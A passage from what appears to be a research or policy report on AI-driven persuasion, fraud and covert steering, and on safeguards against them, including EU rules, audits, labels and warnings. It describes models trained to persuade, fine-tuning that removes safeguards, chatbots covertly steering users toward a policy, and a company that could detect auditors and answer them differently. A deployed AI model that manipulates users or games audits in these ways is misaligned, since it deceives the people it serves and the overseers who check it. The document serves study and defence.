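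| Mechanism | Mass opinion | Mobilisation | Fraud | Covert steering by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information density | Strong: large gain, but not for every model | Strong: works, but less well than other strategies | Absent | Weak: brief asides did little |
| Persuasion post-training | Strong: large gain for open models | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tailoring | Strong: small gain | Weak: mixed results for donations | Strong: more clicks | Weak: memory didn't build trust faster |
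| Targeting | Weak: some groups respond more | Weak: sympathisers sign more | Absent | Weak: simulated users only |
| Repetition | Weak: changes beliefs more than attitudes | Weak: no effect on vaccination plans | Absent | Weak: no clear growth over eight weeks |
| Content volume | Weak: most of it goes unseen | Absent | Weak: more emails, more chances | Doesn't apply |
| Starting and sustaining conversations | Weak: mostly vendors' figures | Absent | Weak: one study of 22 people | Strong: natural openings are rare |
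| Control of distribution | Weak: reach varies enormously | Weak: human-made ads only | Absent | Strong: small effect over eight weeks |

Most of the strong evidence concerns opinions, because researchers can measure them cheaply and ethically. The lack of similar evidence on other mechanisms doesn't show that they are harmless. For example, nobody in these studies trained a model to get signatures or payments, although a reward model could learn from those outcomes as it did from changes in opinion. It might learn more easily, since a payment is a clearer signal than a small shift on a rating scale.

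The table also shows why a single manipulation score would mislead. A model could be mediocre at changing opinions about taxes but excellent at impersonating a colleague.

### What to measure

Developers could start by counting the total claims and the false claims a model makes in a standard set of conversations. Software can do the counting, so it is practical before every release. If a new version makes three times as many claims as the old one, as happened with GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, the company should run a trial with people. The count can't replace the trial, because GPT-5's results show that asking for more information doesn't always make a model more persuasive. The trial should test several prompts and report the result for the most persuasive one, since an attacker can try several too.

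The trial should also include persuasion post-training, at minimum a second model that chooses among a dozen candidate replies. Testing only the finished product can miss what an attacker could build from it. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised the company's new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. For open models, threat models should also consider who has suitable training data. For example, a firm that sends AI texts for campaigns could collect some through that work.

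AI's ability to start and sustain conversations is harder to test, because researchers shouldn't message unsuspecting strangers under fake identities. They could instead recruit volunteers who agree to receive messages from unknown senders over the next six months, much as employers test their staff with harmless phishing emails. Some volunteers would get opening messages written by AI, and others would get ones written by campaign professionals. The researchers would record how many people replied, how many were still talking after ten turns and how many did what the sender wanted. Volunteers would be more alert than the public, but the comparison between AI and professionals would still be informative.

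Control of distribution is a property of the attacker that tests of an AI model can't measure, so the threat model has to specify it. The same chatbot poses very different risks when used by a student with ten new accounts, a campaign with two million phone numbers, or a company whose assistant answers questions for people across a country. For each attacker, the threat model should also estimate how many people they could reach without AI.

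The effect of personal data is worth testing separately when an attacker aims to deceive one person. The German phishing experiment couldn't fully isolate this effect. A better test would randomly assign employees to receive an email about the same conference with or without details of their own work. It should also include some wrong details, because real attackers often have outdated data.

### Why tailoring still belongs in the tests

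Attackers will probably tailor mass persuasion even though tailoring adds little, because it costs almost nothing once they have the data. Tailoring may also become more effective, since the Levers experiments ended in May 2025 and newer models may be better at predicting which argument will work on whom.

An improvement would be hard to see from outside. Journalists can watch a television ad and check its claims, but a private message may have only one reader. A campaign could promise farmers higher food prices and shoppers lower ones without either group noticing the contradiction. That would make it harder for voters to hold a politician to a promise, even if tailoring made the messages no more persuasive.

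Monitoring the effect of tailoring needn't be expensive, because the main question for a threat model is whether tailoring has become as valuable as a good information prompt. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 2,450 people in each of two groups, compared with about 53,000 per group for a gain of 0.43 points. Adjusting for initial opinions would reduce both numbers. A company could add this comparison to its trials of each major new model, and report how many people moved by 40 points or more as well as the average, in case tailoring has a large effect on a small number of people.

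## Which safeguards fit the evidence?

Testing can show that a model is dangerously persuasive, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model. Most safeguards against misuse act on a single mechanism, so their value depends on how much that mechanism matters and how easily an attacker can avoid them. Some of the strictest laws restrict the use of personal data, but using that data adds little to mass persuasion.

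### Rules on targeted political ads

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since October 2025. It allows advertisers and platforms to use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected the data from the people concerned and those people explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. They also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age.

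These conditions would have ruled out Cambridge Analytica's method, since most of the Facebook users in its data had never consented. But even perfect compliance would do little against mass persuasion, because personal data added less than half a point in the Levers study. The regulation doesn't restrict the content of ads, so a campaign can still send everyone the same dense, one-sided argument. It can also place ads beside articles about pensions without using personal data. The restrictions matter more for messages that depend on reaching particular people, such as ads that discourage the other side's supporters from voting.

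Besides persuasion, the regulation's preamble cites privacy, equal opportunities in elections and helping voters understand why they see an ad. Advertisers who use personal data must disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether AI was involved. Journalists, researchers, election observers and rival politicians can request these details. A rival could use them to expose a party that promised farmers higher food prices and shoppers lower ones. These are good reasons for the rules even if tailored ads don't persuade anyone.

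Disclosure has weaknesses too. Companies have up to a month to answer some requests, which is too slow near polling day. A chatbot that writes a new argument for every voter would also be hard to expose, because rivals would have no single ad to answer.

### What happened when the platforms stopped selling political ads

Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU instead of complying with a law about targeting, so the law ended up restricting the ads' reach. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) attributes Google's decision to a definition of political ads that was too broad to apply reliably and a lack of dependable data on local elections in 27 countries. Meta also complained of legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), and objected that the limits on targeting would make ads less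 relevant.

Hungary's election in April 2026 shows how campaigns adapted to the ad bans. According to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), the ruling party, Fidesz, and its allies spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of the country's total on those platforms. To prepare for a campaign without ads, Fidesz organised about 60,000 supporters in a private Facebook group to share and comment on its posts. Once the bans took effect, it also published many short videos and set up new organisations to repeat its messages.

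None of this fully replaced the ads. Political Capital found that the supporter networks increased reach only modestly and that paid ads had reached far more people. Candidates from the opposition party, Tisza, had fewer followers but got twice as many reactions. This fits the wider evidence that producing more content is a poor substitute for controlling distribution.

Some advertisers evaded the bans. Arning reports in *To Ban or not to Ban* that one pro-government group launched 183 political ads worth at least €200,000 on Meta's platforms. Meta identified 84% of them as political, but often only after many voters had seen them. One ad was a cartoon in which a fox warned riverside animals about a new tax. Another advertiser, whose page had only a few hundred followers, ran 380 ads, and some of its videos got hundreds of thousands of views.

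The €200,000 is about 2% of what Fidesz and its allies had spent in nine months. It covers only one group, so the total was higher, but the ban probably still cut paid reach a great deal. Journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking outlet Lakmusz judged the ban's overall effect positive, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Fidesz lost the election, though this doesn't show that the ban contributed.

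The bans also made political advertising harder to study. Liberties, a civil liberties group, reports that Google closed its archive of past political ads and Meta merged its political ads into a general archive. Meta had previously required political advertisers to prove their identity and say who was paying. Advertisers who now disguise their political ads avoid both requirements. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reports that Meta's ban also affected news organisations.

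The Hungarian case is a better test of the platforms' bans than of the regulation. The two largest sellers had left the market, and Liberties notes that Hungary still had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the official campaign.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

A second European law, the AI Act, has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The main provision, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and materially distort people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even without any intent to manipulate. A companion provision prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

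The ban fits the evidence better than a restriction on personal data, because it concerns what a system does to people. It could cover a chatbot that deceives lonely people with no prior data about them. The provision on vulnerabilities is relevant to models that learn to manipulate only the most susceptible users.

But the ban applies only when significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and it's unclear whether a small shift in millions of people's opinions would qualify. A conversation full of true, relevant facts probably isn't manipulative under the law, however persuasive it is. Fraudsters already break the law, so the ban mainly gives legitimate companies a reason to check their products.

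### Accuracy requirements and refusals

A company that runs a model on its own computers can give it a standing instruction to be accurate, which customers can't remove. It can also train the model to refuse some requests or have a second model check its claims. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that such measures can work. An instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief in the theories by roughly two thirds, while arguments against them remained about as persuasive.

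GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without that instruction. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Models from the other three companies in that experiment mostly complied, so a more capable model doesn't automatically have this protection.

Accuracy requirements do much less to limit persuasion when true facts are plentiful. In the Levers study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 17 accurate claims per conversation with the information prompt, more than twice as many as without it. If it could make only those accurate claims, it would probably still be very persuasive about a carbon tax.

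That isn't necessarily a failure, because campaigns are entitled to persuade people with true facts. The requirement would still keep many people from forming false beliefs. But a model could still mislead them with carefully selected truths, and checking each claim separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

These requirements don't constrain openly available models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the accuracy instruction and train the model to stop refusing. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from hosted models. OpenAI has never released GPT-4o for download, but Costello and colleagues used a fine-tuned version that had lost nearly all its safeguards. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore needs to test and monitor the customised versions too.

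### Limits on length and speed

A more direct safeguard could be for a regulator to limit how much text a chatbot produces and how fast. In the throughput test, forcing AI to write short messages at human speed removed its whole advantage over coached debaters. But the slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, as much as the debaters did, and a chatbot under these limits could still talk to thousands of people at once.

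Slowing the AI's responses would also inconvenience users. At the slowed pace, a seven-turn conversation would involve about 11 minutes of waiting. People who want help with a contract or a medical question need long answers, and few would accept this delay to guard against misuse by others.

Limiting how many facts an AI can give would weaken honest persuasion too. A limit that stopped a propagandist from giving 30 facts would also stop a doctor's chatbot from giving 30 facts about vaccines. *Just the Facts* (2026) analysed 1,366 conversations in which AI tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell more when the AI relied more on facts and evidence, or on sources and experts. The researchers didn't randomly assign these strategies, so the link may not be causal, but it matches the Levers results.

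Attackers who run their own models could ignore limits on answer length, which would leave honest services at a disadvantage. It would make more sense for messaging platforms to limit how many strangers an automated account can contact each day. This would reduce unwanted contact without shortening the answers people ask for.

### Fake accounts and provenance marks

Safeguards against false volume have to make fake accounts expensive to create or easy to detect. A platform can demand a phone number, a payment or an identity document before it lets an account post. Suppose an attacker needs 3,000 accounts to harass an election official. If verification raises the price of each account from 20 cents to $10, the total rises from $600 to $30,000. That would deter many individuals, though not a government. But strict checks endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who have good reasons to hide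 their names.

Platforms can also look for accounts that act together. Language models can give every account its own style, but the accounts still have to promote the same people or attack the same targets. Journalists at the Hungarian news site Telex found a network of about 2,000 fake pages and profiles that boosted Fidesz politicians by liking their posts. Platforms might find such a network by comparing which posts accounts like, but they would miss it if they compared only texts.

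Platforms seem to be bad at detecting coordination. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* reviewed three platforms during the Hungarian campaign and found that they acted on individual items people reported but missed patterns across accounts and campaigns. Detection also risks punishing real people who coordinate, as the 60,000 supporters in the Fidesz Facebook group did. Political Capital notes that fake accounts are harder to detect when they operate alongside genuine activists.

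Provenance marks are hidden signals that identify content as AI-generated. The AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the deadline for systems on the market before August 2026 was 2 December. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

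Marks that identify content as AI-generated could help in some cases. Political Capital found that AI-generated videos got through the platforms' ad filters particularly easily. If the videos had carried marks, Meta could have sent every marked ad from a newly created page to a human reviewer. Marks in text are less useful, because rewording can remove them and people who run open models don't have to add them. Marks also don't show whether content is false or an account is fake, and although a fake account's profile picture might carry one, its likes can't.

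### Audits of chatbots

An AI company that wanted to steer its users would control the accuracy rules, the marks and the accounts, so the safeguard has to come from outside the company. Auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts every week and compare the answers. If 5 out of 200 answers about job losses recommended universal basic income (UBI) in March, and 40 out of 200 did after an update in April, the auditors could ask the company to explain the increase.

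The stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that auditors would need to prompt with ordinary questions about jobs, taxes and household budgets. Asking directly about universal basic income (UBI) would have been a poor test, because the chatbot brought it up only when it fitted the conversation. The study's figures imply that this happened in roughly 3 or 4% of conversations, so an audit of 1,000 ordinary conversations would find about 30 to 40 that mention UBI.

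The chatbot also argued against whatever view each person already held. An auditor who averaged its answers across accounts with different views might have found them balanced. Audits should therefore compare how a chatbot treats users with different stated opinions, ages and histories.

Safeguards need to check more than factual accuracy. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues in which chatbots' accurate summaries of historical events shifted people's opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. The effects were modest and came from how the summaries framed events. An audit could detect such a slant by comparing several companies' models, but it couldn't show whether anyone intended it. A sudden change is easier to judge than a constant slant because there is often no agreed neutral answer for comparison.

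Users can't replace auditors. In a University of Washington study, about half of the people who talked to a politically biased model recognised the bias when asked afterwards. Yet PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* reports that the model influenced them as much as it influenced those who didn't recognise the bias.

A company might recognise auditors' accounts and treat them differently, as a car maker might program an engine to run cleanly during emissions tests. Auditors could reduce this risk by asking volunteers to donate real conversations. Large customers can also demand evidence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the US would require companies selling AI to the federal government to measure its political bias. Such measurements are less convincing if the company makes them itself.

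### Labels that identify AI

The AI Act also requires visible labels. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, from August 2026 users must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and publishers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. People have a reasonable claim to this information, but it may not make them harder to persuade.

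Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly all of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the data rule out a reduction of more than about a fifth of the effect.

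The word "expert" may have made the label more flattering than a plain notice would be. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes mixed results, including an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. But people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. Labels may be more useful against deception about identity, as when a scammer's chatbot poses as a potential partner, although scammers are the people least likely to add them.

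### Warnings about persuasion

A warning about what AI might be trying to do seems to work better than a label. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text telling people that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models usually argued against the person's initial view.

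Across both experiments, people who saw a warning changed their views 48% less than people who didn't (95% interval 37 to 60%). This was an average reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

The 48% reduction could understate or overstate the warning's effect. The experiments had no group that talked to a neutral AI, and people with strong views often give a more moderate answer the second time they see a question. A warning can't prevent that change, so it may have reduced genuine persuasion by more than 48%. But some participants may have guessed the warning's purpose and reported less change than they felt. Participants also read the warning immediately before the conversation, whereas people who see the same notice every day may stop noticing it, as they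 do with cookie banners.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helps people resist its influence. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that biased models had less influence on people who already knew something about AI. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would have the same effect.

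Warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. They instructed the model to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

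Some participants first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, which reduced the correction by 23%. A stronger version added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). It reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, the share who completely abandoned it fell from 34% to 22%. An even-handed warning that AI can be biased reduced the correction less than either partisan version.

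People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards, by 0.10 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust, but their 95% interval includes a fall of up to 2.35 points out of 100. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that fall is 0.09 standard deviations, so the two results hardly conflict.

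A politician who dislikes what chatbots say about a policy can call them biased, and the politician's supporters will then learn less from the chatbots' accurate answers. Public warnings should therefore describe what any AI can do and avoid accusing a particular company of favouring one party.

Neither study shows whether a general warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to an honest or a dishonest chatbot, with or without a warning. If the warning reduced the dishonest chatbot's effect by 4 points and the honest one's by 2, the experiment would need about 4,900 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that 2-point difference. This assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers would need fewer people if they adjusted for initial opinions.
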